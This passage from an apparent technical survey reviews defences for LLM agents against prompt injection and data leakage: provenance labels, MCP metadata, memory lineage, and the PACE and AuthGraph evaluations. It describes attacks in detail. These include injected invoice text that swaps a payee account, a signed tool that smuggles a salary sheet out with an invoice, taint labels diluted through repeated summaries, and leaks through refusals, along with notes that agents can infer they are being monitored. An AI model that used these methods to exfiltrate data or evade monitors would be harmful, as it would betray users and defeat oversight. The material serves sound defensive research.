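Tether's tracer stops when the foreground command finishes. If the command leaves another program running, Tether pauses that program and uses the policy to decide whether it may continue. If the program resumes, it can copy files without any record.

Databases create a different gap, because the program that stores the data runs separately from the commands that use it. Under Tether's published rules, data could lose its label this way. Suppose a command that prints nothing loads the Sensitive inventory into a PostgreSQL database. The benchmark policy allows this because PostgreSQL is a local service. An upload changes no labels, so the database keeps its default label, Internal, which is lower than Sensitive. If the agent then exports the same rows to a new file, the file is labeled Internal, and the policy lets Internal files go to outside sites.

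Sistla and colleagues treat databases as out of scope for this policy and describe a stricter version that blocks connections to them. The stricter version closes the gap but also stops legitimate database work, and they report no false-positive rate for it. Raising the whole database to Sensitive after the upload would be less drastic, but every later query would then return Sensitive data. Labeling individual rows would be more precise, but the monitor would have to determine which rows contributed to each query's answer.

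### Labels inside tool calls

When a tool runs on someone else's server, the host can't trace its system calls and needs another way to get labels. Microsoft and GitHub put them in a metadata field called `_meta`, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) already provides in tool calls and results. A client that doesn't understand the labels can ignore them. Here is a shortened version of Microsoft's example, a call that sends a chat message, with names in place of user numbers:

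```
"_meta": {
  "com.github.ifc/labels": {
    "$": { "integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": "public" },
    "$.arguments.content": {
      "integrity": "trusted",
      "confidentiality": ["Alex", "Priya"]
    }
  }
}
```

The dollar sign refers to the whole call, and the longer path refers to the text of the message. Parts without a label take one from the parts around or inside them. The format can therefore give each argument its own label, as FIDES and PACT require.

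A server can also use the metadata to publish a policy for each tool. Microsoft's prototype uses Rego for these policies and adds the ability to look up the label of any argument and to call certain read-only tools for current facts, such as who belongs to a chat channel.

Most servers don't send labels, so Microsoft has released an open-source gateway that sits between the client and the server and adds them. For each tool, a developer supplies a schema for the result, a Python function that computes the result's labels from the arguments' labels, and a policy. This is a lot of work for a server with dozens of tools, and a mistake in a tool's function gives every result of that tool the wrong label.

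Microsoft suggests a simpler option based on hints that MCP tools can already carry, such as whether a tool only reads data and whether it interacts with the outside world. The gateway or client would treat every argument as something that may flow into the result. It would label results from the outside world untrusted and results from any tool that requires a login private. A read-only tool that stays within a closed system could always run, while a read-only tool that contacts outside systems could run only with public arguments.

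In both schemes, the server supplies some of the information, so a dishonest server can label its results trusted and public. Microsoft says an attacker can't manipulate the labels, which is true of an outsider who plants text but not of whoever runs the server. A client could limit the damage by setting a minimum label for each server and joining it with the label the server reports. A join can only add restrictions, so the server could make its data look more dangerous than the minimum but not safer.

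### What has shipped

By the middle of 2026, each part of this system was available in some form, but none was on by default or complete.

| Component | Latest reported status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | June 2026: sends labels if the client asks for them in a header | One label for each result |
| Labelling gateway | June 2026: open-source prototype | Selected tools for Microsoft's email, chat and other work services |
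| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line | June 2026: experimental, behind the flag FIDES_IFC | Selected tools from GitHub's server, no other servers |
| FIDES in Agent Framework | May 2026: experimental, in the core Python package from version 1.3.0 | Any tool the developer labels |

Copilot CLI keeps one context label and attaches it to each call as a whole, even though the format allows a label on each argument. It therefore over-taints in the same way as the basic planner in the FIDES research.

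Agent Framework is closer to the full design. One component records labels after each tool call, and another enforces the rules before each call. By default, the framework hides untrusted results in variables, as the research version does, though it allows only one exchange per query to the quarantined model. Developers can turn off the hiding to make the agent easier to debug, but the main model then reads the untrusted text directly, and the rest of the run counts as untrusted. Microsoft calls this labeling conservative and is considering narrower labels.

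None of this is part of the protocol yet. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog listed five open proposals for new tool annotations or related features. They include *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations*, a draft by GitHub and OpenAI based on problems they had encountered in production, and three narrower proposals for hints about trusted tools, secrets and unsafe output. An unofficial copy of the working group's page from July 2026 still lists the GitHub and OpenAI proposal as a draft. Until the protocol adopts a standard, one company's client may be unable to interpret labels from another company's server.

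### Tools that remember earlier calls

A server may report its labels accurately even though the tool contains hidden code. FIDES and CaMeL label a tool's result mainly from the tool's identity and the inputs to the current call, which works only if earlier calls don't influence the result. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) names the underlying assumption "invocation purity", meaning that whatever a call sends to a destination depends only on data that the destination may see.

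They break it with a tool that extracts text from scanned documents. The tool has a valid signature from its real publisher and does its job. It runs as one long-lived process, so it can remember what it has handled:

1. The agent gives the tool a salary sheet, which only the HR department may see.
2. Later, the agent gives it an invoice, which an outside text-recognition service may see.
3. Hidden code adds the salary sheet to the request that sends the invoice to that service.

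In this attack, the signature is valid, the destination is on the permitted list, and the reply gets the invoice's label. MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's tool for restricting MCP servers, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address but missed this attack in every trial, because it controls where a process sends data without checking which documents the data came from.

Aun and colleagues found a similar failure in CaMeL. A tool received the body of a private email in one call and returned it in the next. CaMeL's policy stopped the agent from emailing the original body to an untrusted recipient, but CaMeL labelled the returned copy public, so the policy let the agent send it. The test relied on the developer having declared that the tool had no side effects, which CaMeL does not verify. The researchers did not test FIDES, saying they had no code for it, although Agent Framework had included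 an implementation since May.

Their own defence, germline execution, controls what data the tool's code can reach. The host loads the tool once into a clean process that never receives user data. For every call, it makes temporary copies of that process, one for each group of destinations with the same permissions, and gives each copy only the data its destinations may receive. In the invoice example, the copy that contacts the outside service never receives the salary sheet. The host deletes the copies after the call. A tool that needs to keep data between calls must store it in a slot outside the process, where the host keeps a label with the data.

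The researchers ran 51 attacks three times each:

| Defence | Runs that leaked data, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check only | 114 (74.5%) |
| Labels computed for each call | 108 (70.6%) |
| Those labels, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a new process for each call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution with one copy for all destinations | 9 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 |

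Starting a new process for every call clears the tool's memory, but data can still leak when one call contains two documents with different permissions. The separate copies handle that case.

Aun and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves and counted a leak only when a marker string appeared in an encoding their detector could read. They also prove that the guarantee holds for any encoding the tool uses if the labels are right, the copies are properly isolated and nobody passes information through timing. The design protects only against leaks, so a malicious tool could still return false results or send a harmful command to a permitted service. Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

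The host can't copy a tool that runs on a remote server, so germline execution assumes that any reply from the tool may contain anything the server has permission to receive. In one test, a remote tool leaked two items when the host computed labels for each call and none under this worst-case assumption. But the assumption also blocked three public posts that used an honest remote tool, compared with one under ordinary labels.

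### Memory from an earlier session

Agents increasingly keep notes between sessions, and a context label that lasts for only one run can't protect those notes. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent*, an agent saves an attacker-supplied document with a confidential revenue forecast on day 1. On day 4, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent uses the saved note. NeuroTaint can still trace the note's origin on day 4 because it writes its label data to disk at the end of the first session and reloads it at the start of the second.

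*AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, labels each memory entry separately. A single label combining everything in a long-running memory would, according to the paper, soon mark it all as both untrusted and secret, making most of it unusable. The system also never shares highly sensitive entries with other agents automatically. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that these labels have to be mandatory, because otherwise the system can't distinguish one user's preferences from a group's confidential working methods, and leaks between sessions become the normal outcome.

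Labels on entries still have to survive rewriting. Suppose an agent reads a malicious page, summarises it and saves the summary. The agent is the real author of the summary, so a digital signature correctly identifies the agent and gives no hint of the page. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, address this by storing a derivation record with each entry. Besides the text, an entry contains:

- its writer and the time of writing
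- fingerprints of the original source and of the prompt context
- one of four trust levels: trusted, derived from trusted data, derived from untrusted data, or external
- a list of parent entries, with a weight for how strongly each one influenced the text
- a signature that covers all the other fields

An entry inherits the untrusted label if a chain of links connects it to an external source and every link's weight is at least a threshold *τ*. The agent may still read the entry, but a guardrail refuses any sensitive action that depends on it.

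The weights are estimates, from a second language model or from the first model's internal attention values, and they can weaken over a long chain of summaries. Ouyang and Hou simulate a judge whose estimate for the *k*th link is:

- *w*ₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

The first five weights are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.30, text keeps its untrusted label through four rounds of summarising and loses it in the fifth. An attacker who can wait for enough summaries could therefore get text into memory without the label. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of 0.10 or less if the system allows five rounds, but a lower threshold also labels more harmless entries as untrusted.

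In a scripted test with three kinds of memory attack, signatures alone stopped one kind and MemLineage stopped all three. On six AgentDojo banking pairs, with the agent deliberately made vulnerable, the attack succeeded six times with no defence, six times with signatures alone and never with MemLineage. These tests show that the mechanism works when the weights are good. They used a fixed sequence of attacks, so they don't show what happens when an attacker writes text to make the weights too low.

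A derivation record also helps when someone discovers a bad source after the agent has used it. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory that several agents share, stores the owner, permitted readers and parent entries with each record, because the text of a note can't show that one of its ancestors is no longer trusted. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports that current defences usually check an entry only when the agent writes it, and calls for expiry dates, version histories and rollback like those in databases. Deleting a bad entry is easy, but the survey finds no method guaranteed to remove its influence on everything the agent has written since.

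## Attacks and tasks that lineage checks handle badly

A monitor can correctly label where every value came from and still give the wrong verdict, because a value's origin doesn't always determine whether the agent should use it.

### Paying the account number on an invoice

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. The request names no account, so the agent must take the account number from the file, which an outsider wrote. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) call such a request param-open in *AutoDojo*, because the user names the action but leaves its parameters to the content. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, describes a matching attack in which hidden text in a legitimate-looking invoice makes the assistant replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's.

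PACT treats the account as a target, which by default must come from the user. It therefore blocks the payment whether the bill is genuine or altered. A developer can add an exception that lets bills supply account numbers, but then PACT allows the payment in both cases. The default rule depends on the agent being able to get the right value from a trusted source, which it can't do here.

A stateless payee list checks the account against a fixed set of approved accounts and ignores where the account came from. The table applies each rule to four bills. The verdicts follow from the rules and are not measurements.

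| Rule for the recipient | Genuine bill, approved supplier | Genuine bill, new supplier | Altered bill, attacker's account | Altered bill, another approved payee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage: only from the user | blocks (wrong) | blocks (wrong) | blocks | blocks |
| Lineage with an exception for bills | allows | allows | allows (wrong) | allows (wrong) |
| Stateless payee list | allows | blocks (wrong) | blocks | allows (wrong) |

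The list is the better check for regular suppliers, provided that whoever adds an account gets the number from somewhere other than the bill.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a rule of this sort in *NOMOS*. Their system turns a written policy into fixed rules for tool calls, and its banking rule permits payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. The rule is not strictly stateless, because the history comes from a tool result, but it works much like a payee list. They compared the system with the version of Progent in which a language model writes a policy for each request. Both ran on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the same open-weight model, gemma-4-26B.

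| | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The difference between the two defences when there is no attack is not statistically significant, since there are only 16 tasks. Progent's failures are more informative. Of the 16 attacks that got through, 12 came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the other four came from refunds. None of the requests named the recipient's account, so a policy written from the request could not restrict it. NOMOS stopped all 37 attempts to pay the attacker in those tasks.

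NOMOS also made both of the errors shown in the table for the payee list. It blocked the genuine payment in one bill task because the account appeared only in the bill. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent sent the injected payment to someone already in the transaction history, which the rule permits.

*APEX* (2026) shows how narrow an exception for untrusted text can be. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice announces a €100 increase, and an attacker has added text that changes the recipient. The agent's contract for this task lets it take only the increase from the notice, while the recipient comes from the bank's records. Code then checks that the old rent plus the increase equals the proposed payment of €1,200, and the agent completes the update without using the attacker's account. The attacker in this example didn't change the €100,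 but a false increase would pass the same check, so the exception limits what an attacker can change without making the number reliable. It also depends on the bank already having the landlord's account, which it would not have for a new supplier.

The remaining option is human confirmation, which *A2AS* recommends for sensitive values such as bank accounts. But it concedes that employees can't be relied on to verify invoice details at scale. In Anthropic's experiment, most paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, which supports this concern.

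*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares asking a person to approve a tool with asking them to approve an exact call. Approving a tool in effect permits one call, and an injected call can use up that permission before the user's own call does. Approving the exact call avoids this and still lets the user's replies through. If a bill has been altered, however, the exact call shows the attacker's account number, and the person has no reason to object unless they compare it with an earlier invoice or ask the supplier.

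### Harmful content in a permitted field

When an agent emails a summary of evil.com to boss@company.com, PACT lets the page determine the email's body. The page can therefore make the summary false or add a link to a fraudulent site, and the monitor will allow the email because the recipient is correct. Fan and colleagues state that PACT's guarantee does not cover such attacks. The rule treats the body as an argument without authority, but people act on what they read. If the boss pays a bill because it is listed as overdue in the summary, the page has caused a payment without changing any protected argument.

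Setting the agent's plan in advance doesn't solve this problem. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent that emails calendar information to a man named John. Even if the plan fixes the steps and the recipient, an injection in the calendar can alter the email's content.

Fan and colleagues also ran PACT on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers many risks besides prompt injection. PACT blocked 90.1% of the cases that risked property loss but only 48.1% of those involving misinformation. It also blocked 60.7% of the benchmark's harmless cases. The harmless and misinformation cases contain different tasks, but PACT probably has little ability to detect misinformation, since it blocked the harmless cases more often.

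The same difficulty affects requests for a judgement. An agent that reviews a paper or ranks products has to read text by people with an interest in the result, and that text is supposed to influence the outcome. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the attack judgment manipulation and notes that it works even if the agent never mistakes data for a command. If *J*(*q*, *d*) is the agent's decision on request *q* after reading data *d*, the paper's requirement amounts to:

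- *J*(*q*, *d*) = *J*(*q*, *d*′) whenever *d* and *d*′ differ only in ways that are irrelevant to the task

A provenance label can't separate an honest product description from a manipulated one, because both have the same source. The monitor would have to identify which sentences are relevant to a buyer, and that depends on their meaning. A stateless scan might catch a crude instruction to rank the product first, but it would have the same trouble with a well-written false claim.

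### A trusted label on an attacker's text

Developers usually label data by the tool or field it comes from, assuming that outsiders can't write there. When that assumption is wrong, the monitor correctly identifies an argument's source but assigns that source too high a trust level. Better source inference would not fix this problem.

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of a contact record with the name Alice and an email address that an outsider supplied. The monitor can stop an email to that address if the developer labels the name trusted and the address untrusted, but it lets the email through if the developer labels the whole record trusted. Field labels therefore help only when someone knows who can edit each field, and that may change, for example when a company starts letting customers update their own details.

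Even a field too short to hold an instruction can affect what an agent does. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES hid the untrusted subject lines from the planner but showed it the amounts and dates, which had trusted labels. The planner treated a large transaction as suspicious and changed the password without seeing its subject line. Costa and colleagues consider this permissible because the context stayed trusted throughout.

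But in a real account, whoever sends a payment also chooses the amount, so an outsider might trigger the password change with a number that the monitor treats as trusted. The label in the test meant only that none of the benchmark's injections used that field.

Wrong labels don't affect a stateless check, since it doesn't use any. A fixed rule against changing passwords would still apply, but it would also refuse users who want the change.

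### Influence on the choice of action

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare two reports and look up an unfamiliar term online. Text on a web page then leads the agent to delete one of the reports. The file's path came from the user, so it meets PACT's requirement for a target and the monitor allows the deletion. Fan and colleagues call this a tool-selection attack and leave it out of scope. PACT's rule assumes an attacker has to control an argument, but here the attacker only needs to influence which tool the agent calls.

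A stateless policy written for the request could easily stop this attack, because the user didn't ask to delete anything. FIDES's label on the decision to call a tool could also stop it. But if the planner itself has read the page, over-tainting would also block other consequential calls that the user wanted.

Both approaches have little to check an action against when the user lets the content determine the action, as in "do the tasks on my list". Ma and colleagues call these requests action-open. In their benchmark, a language model repeatedly rewrites an injection, and its only feedback is how often each version succeeded. Across ten defences, attacks succeeded much more often on action-open tasks than on tasks where the user named the action.

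Many of those defences filter text or change the prompt, so this result is more about the kind of task than about lineage. It still applies to lineage checks, because if the user has named no action, the monitor has no trusted instruction to compare the agent's choice with. Ma and colleagues make a similar point about defences outside the model, which need a clear specification of what the agent is meant to do. Progent did well in their main comparison, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, and rewriting the attacks raised it for all of them except Progent. Against PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect injections, it rose from zero to 28.0%.

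Confidentiality labels can also fail to reveal an attacker's influence on the choice of action. In one case from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the user plans to post a secret report on a public status page, but an injection makes the agent send the report as a message instead. The user had already decided to make the report public, so a rule about who may read it would probably not block the message.

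An agent's choice of action can also reveal a secret without copying it, for example if the agent messages a supplier only when sales have risen. Costa and colleagues exclude these implicit flows from FIDES's guarantee, along with leaks through timing or the length of network packets. The removal test in *Ghost in the Agent* could detect the secret's influence on the action, but only after the run.

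### What an agent can learn from a refusal

A guardrail creates its own implicit flow whenever the agent can tell that a call was refused. Chinaei calls the resulting leak causality laundering. An injection leads the agent to request something protected, and the guardrail refuses. The agent infers something from the refusal, such as that a file exists, and mentions it in a later message to an outsider.

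The message contains nothing from the file, because the agent never read it. The file's label therefore never reaches the message, and a record of data flows has no link between the two calls. Chinaei's definition has four conditions:

- the monitor refuses an action
- a later action has an effect that someone can observe
- no data returned by a tool connects the two
- the later action would have been different without the refusal, or if the agent had not learned of it

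A blocked call can still affect the rest of the run, which a monitor that records only successful calls will miss. Guardrails often report refusals deliberately. FIDES reports a blocked call to the planner so that the planner can continue with the task, Progent can return an error message, and LeanGuard can name the rule that failed. These messages help an uncompromised agent recover, but a detailed reason also gives a hijacked agent more information to pass on.

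A single refusal usually reveals little, but a series of requests can reveal which resources are protected, since *n* answers of "allowed" or "refused" carry up to *n* bits. The agent might also pass what it has learned through another tool, for instance to turn it into a number, which makes its source harder to recognise.

Chinaei's remedy is the Agentic Reference Monitor, which keeps a graph of tool calls, their results, the fields in those results, and refusals. It handles a refusal in three steps:

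1. It adds the refused call to the graph as a node.
2. It draws a link, called a counterfactual edge, from that node to the agent's next call.
3. It refuses any call that can be reached from a refusal through such a link.

In the test, the agent tries to read /etc/shadow, the file where Linux stores encrypted passwords, and the monitor blocks it. The agent then tries to send an email that reads "shadow file exists". A simpler monitor that checks only whether a value appeared earlier in the run allows the email, but the Agentic Reference Monitor blocks it. Its check takes under a millisecond because it uses no language model.

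This is weak evidence that the remedy works in practice. Chinaei wrote all three test scenarios, and only this one concerns refusals. The other two involve a value that passes through an intermediate tool and a record with mixed labels, which PACT and FIDES are also designed to handle. The simpler monitor was deliberately minimal and does not represent either of those systems. The test used no language model, so it doesn't show how often an agent would draw such an inference or act on it. Chinaei cites experiments by Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio in which agents inferred from blocked actions that someone was monitoring them.

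The scenario also leaks less than it appears to, because the agent learns only that the path is protected. The monitor matches the path against a fixed list before anything checks whether the file exists, so it would refuse the request in the same way if the file were missing. The agent could learn whether the file exists if the responses differed, such as "permission denied" for a file that exists and "file not found" for one that doesn't. Giving the same response in both cases would remove that leak without any graph.

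The marking rule depends only on timing. Suppose a user asks for a summary of five files and one of them is off limits. After refusing that file, the monitor would also refuse the request for the next one, although the user is entitled to read it. Any false block by another rule would cause at least one more false block. Chinaei acknowledges that the rule will produce false alarms, but the tests don't measure how many.

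The published algorithm may have a more serious problem, because it records every refusal, including those caused by the marking rule itself. Followed literally, it would refuse the call after a block, record that as a new refusal, and refuse the next call too, so one blocked request would stop the agent from using tools for the rest of the session. If the software drops the mark after one call instead, a harmless call after the block would clear the mark, and the message after it would pass. Chinaei's warning that the rule can miss delayed leaks fits this second version better.

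Chinaei suggests adjustable time windows and conditions on the graph's structure as refinements. Applying the mark only to sinks would let the agent keep reading files, but it would still delay a legitimate email sent just after a refusal. Rerunning the agent without the refusal would be more precise, but it has the same drawbacks as the other removal tests.

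## Running both kinds of check before the same call

A payee list can stop a payment to an unknown account regardless of where the account number came from, and a lineage check can stop a secret file from being sent out under another name. PACE, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, runs both kinds of check before the same call. Its path check looks for recorded routes from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe action and tries to cut them. Its effect check compares the effects the call would have against the authority derived from the user's request. The effect check resembles Conseca's rules for each request, but it isn't strictly stateless because it also keeps a budget and consults provenance records.

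Li and colleagues argue that reviewing a tool before installation can't replace a check at dispatch. For example, a mail tool's code might always call send_email(body), while its written instructions specify how the model should compose the body. One version could specify a fixed template and another a password copied from the context. A code review can't distinguish the two versions because their code is identical. The difference appears only when the model proposes a message.

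### One email in four phases

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the full text of evil.com to boss@company.com. The agent fetches the page, copies its text exactly and proposes the email. PACE handles the call in four phases:

1. **Propose.** The host freezes the call so that the agent can't alter it later. It finds the recipient in the user's request and the body in the earlier web result, then adds both links to a graph of the run. It also lists the call's effects and turns the request into a capability, which is a permission with set limits.
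2. **Cut and certify.** The path check finds a route from the page to the outgoing email and proposes a cut. The effect check tests nine conditions, such as whether the capability covers this recipient and whether any budget remains. Separate verifiers recompute the evidence for both.
3. **Enforce.** The host applies the combined decision before the tool runs. It can block the call, rewrite an argument, make a resource read-only, cap the spending or let the call through.
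4. **Finalize.** The host records whether the call ran and what it did. Any returned data gets an identifier and an origin, which the checks can use from the next call onwards.

The path check chooses the cheaper of two cuts, using costs that the deployment sets:

- cost of the cut = min(cost of blocking the call, cost of severing every argument that a suspect source reaches)

Severing an argument is an option only if the deployment can guarantee that the call would have happened without that argument. The deployment can rarely guarantee this when a language model chose the call, so the path check usually blocks the whole call.

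If the deployment counts outgoing email as unsafe, the path check in this example would block both the email the user asked for and a hijacked version addressed to eve@evil.com. The effect check can tell them apart because the request authorises only the boss's address. PACE records the source of each argument, but its path check is often as coarse as a monitor that keeps one label for the whole call.

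If the agent summarises the page instead, the path check can make the opposite mistake. The summary matches no recorded value, so the graph may not link it to the page. PACE's search for re-encoded secrets misses paraphrases and translations, so it doesn't help.

### The certified version and the tested version

The fate of the requested email depends on the version of PACE. PACE-C, the certified version, keeps the path check's block. If a cut rewrites the call instead, PACE-C runs the effect check again on the result. PACE-P, the version in all the experiments, is more permissive:

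- It can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it.
- It can apply a repair that the deployment declared in advance, without running the effect check again.
- It can release a call whose effects are all labelled reversible, internal and temporary, even if the call fails the authority or budget condition.

PACE-P can therefore send the email, but the page can still influence the outgoing message. Li and colleagues prove that separation holds only if the host blocks the call or severs every suspect argument, and restoring the call does neither. PACE-P keeps the narrower guarantee that an irreversible or outward effect beyond the user's authority can happen only through a declared repair, provided the labels and permissions are right and every call passes through the monitor.

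Restoration was common on AgentDyn. The path check proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls (88%), while the effect check accepted 6,190. Li and colleagues attribute the recovery of completed tasks there to restored calls. They didn't test PACE-C, which offers a stronger guarantee, so its utility hasn't been measured.

### Which part provides the security

Li and colleagues tested PACE-P on eight benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B. Their main comparison reports attack success rates for 79 combinations of attack type and model. PACE had the lowest rate in 62, tied for lowest in 14 and had a higher rate than a competitor in three. On the full benchmarks, the agent's utility was at most 2.92 percentage points lower with PACE than without a defense.

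For example, the most effective AgentDojo attack against GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded every time without a defence and 8.1% of the time with PACE. Task completion fell only slightly with PACE, from 73.8% to 72.1%. With CaMeL, the attack success rate was 36.1% and the agent completed 57.0% of tasks.

The comparison with other defences is less reliable than the comparison with no defence. Li and colleagues ran all the other defences themselves and had to adapt some to new benchmarks. With Qwen on WASP, their version of FIDES had a worst attack success rate of 40.5%, compared with 19.0% for no defence. Their table for PASB, a benchmark for personal agents, also appears to contain a copying error, because five consecutive figures for CaMeL are identical to those for an unrelated defence on ASB.

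An ablation, a test that switches parts of a system on and off, gives better evidence about lineage. Li and colleagues ran all eight combinations of PACE's three parts with Qwen on the same 1,167 cases. The third part, boundary adaptation, is mainly responsible for preventing needless refusals. The table shows results for six of these combinations on three benchmarks.

| Parts in use | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | PASB: attacks that succeeded |
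|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% | 41.4% |
| Path check | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.0% |
| Effect check | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Path and effect checks | 0.0% | 65.2% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Effect check and boundary adaptation | 0.0% | 66.2% | 0.0% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| All three | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% |

The path check alone stopped the AgentDojo and AgentDyn attacks by blocking most useful work as well. The effect check alone stopped nearly all the attacks and let the agent complete many more tasks. Li and colleagues credit the effect check with most of the security gain and state that the full combination has no demonstrated security benefit of its own.

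Adding the path check to the other two parts lowered attack success only on WASP, where the rates fell from 8.3% and 16.7% to zero. With only 24 cases in total, the drop probably amounts to three attacks. Boundary adaptation alone also reduced both rates to zero.

The ablation also qualifies the claim about utility, because the complete system reduced task completion from 66.7% to 33.3% on the 60 AgentDyn cases tested. On the full AgentDyn benchmark, the loss was less than three points. The ablation was a single run with one model, and Li and colleagues don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

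### What the ablation implies for lineage

These results are stronger evidence against PACE's path check than against lineage in general. The row for the effect check doesn't represent a purely stateless system, because the switch for that check also turns on the component that combines the verdicts, and some effect conditions use provenance records. The path check usually has to block a whole call, whereas PACT can accept an untrusted body and reject an untrusted recipient.

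How useful lineage is also depends on whether the user's request determines the correct arguments. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. A compromised hotel listing contains an instruction to use flight code EVIL-123. Booking a flight is part of the task and the code is well formed, but the user couldn't have named the right code in advance.

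Their system, AuthGraph, derives a rule from the request before the agent reads any outside text. The rule requires the flight code to come from search_flights. That search returned FL-456 and FL-789, so AuthGraph blocks the booking. This check needs only a record of which tool returned which value, much like Sapien's rule for refunds. If the attacker controls the flight search itself, the false code passes. Wang, Li and Tian leave that case out of scope.

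With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 40% to 1% while the agent completed 76% of tasks. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 39% to 2% and the agent completed 51% of tasks. AuthGraph also restricts which tools the agent may call, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of checking sources.

PACE's adaptive test leaves this question open too. Li and colleagues used Qwen to rewrite injections for 30 AgentDojo pairs, with up to 50 episodes for each pair. The rewriting model could see the agent's calls and which condition had failed. It succeeded on 21 pairs without a defence and on none with PACE. If the pairs are independent, zero successes in 30 gives this one-sided 95% upper bound on the true success rate:

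- 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

An attack that works on 9.5% of such pairs would fail on all 30 in one test out of twenty. Li and colleagues report a two-sided interval that extends to 11.4%. The agent proposed the attacker's call in 14 of the 30 pairs, so PACE never had to block it in the other 16.

The sample also included only goals outside the user's authority, which the effect check is designed to stop. In an audit of all 629 AgentDojo pairs, the attacker's call failed the authority condition in 375. It passed that condition in the other 254, although another condition might still have stopped it. Banking, which the adaptive test left out, accounted for 84 of those 254 pairs. A lineage check would matter most for attacks that fall within the user's authority.

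### Order and repair

If two checks only accept or refuse a call and the stricter verdict wins, their order doesn't affect the result. Besanson proves this in *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) and shows that adding another such check never makes the system more permissive. The host can therefore run the faster check first to save time. This result doesn't cover PACE-P, because its effect check can overrule a block.

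Order starts to matter when a check can change the call. Suppose an agent proposes to buy 100 parts with a budget of €600. It has the price as €5 each, but the correct price is €10. One check corrects prices and another reduces the quantity to fit the budget:

- **Price first:** 100 × €10 = €1,000, so the budget check reduces the order to 60 parts.
- **Budget first:** 100 × €5 = €500, so the quantity stays at 100. The price correction then raises the cost to €1,000.

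Besanson tested two such repairs on 243 combinations of prices, quantities and budgets, and the order in which they ran changed the outcome in 86. His solution is to rerun every check on the repaired action. In the example, the budget check would then refuse the purchase of 100 parts. The order of repairs still matters, because one order results in a purchase of 60 parts and the other in no purchase. Besanson's tests used no language model and don't show how often such conflicts occur in practice.

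Removing untrusted data can cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent proposes to delete the files in a folder that match a filter it copied from a web page. Removing the filter would satisfy the path check, but the tool might then delete every file in the folder. The effect check passed a narrower deletion, so its result doesn't apply to the new call. PACE-C would check the new call, but PACE-P might not if the change were a declared repair.

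Ordinary software can also change a call after approval. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a gateway that approves a payment to "merchant 9". An adapter then translates the call for the payment service. It is supposed to replace that name with the merchant's account, but it inserts the attacker's account instead. The call still passes a rule that checks only the tool's name, and a digital signature proves only that the adapter produced the call.

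Zheng and Yang's system requires a signed record from a trusted directory linking "merchant 9" to the final account. If the directory lists the wrong account, the payment still passes. The system allowed no harmful effects in 2,560 simulated attacks, while the best incomplete configuration allowed them in 65.6%. Zheng and Yang, who founded a security company, chose the faults themselves and describe the results as conformance tests.

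*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* addresses the same problem by converting each call to one standard form. Separate approvals for the protected fields, the effect and the decision to act must all refer to that form. The monitor rejects any protected field whose provenance is unknown, out of date or altered by a repair. In 400 code-repository runs, the agent completed 231 tasks safely, and no unauthorised field, effect or call got through.

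A person's approval can become outdated in the same way. *From Approval to Execution* (2026) compares what someone approved with what the software ran, and reports that five controls prevented 60 out-of-scope effects in its tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a release step that deploys a version without checking that it is the one that passed the tests. Tying the approval to a specific version prevents this mismatch.

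These cases suggest the following order:

1. Refuse calls that a fixed rule forbids in every circumstance.
2. Resolve names and default values, and make any repairs.
3. Run the request's rules and the lineage check on the resulting call.
4. If a person has to decide, show them that exact call.
5. Run the approved call once, and repeat the checks if the call or any relevant data has changed.

### Six actions

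The division of work between the two checks depends on the action. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* treats the entire text of a shell command as capable of changing what happens, so shell commands need especially close inspection. An agent can safely quote an untrusted error log in a public comment if the site treats the quotation as plain text. If the comment can trigger a bot or a command, the quoted text needs the same scrutiny as other instructions.

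The table assumes that the user requested each action. Its entries apply the rules and cases above and don't come from an experiment.

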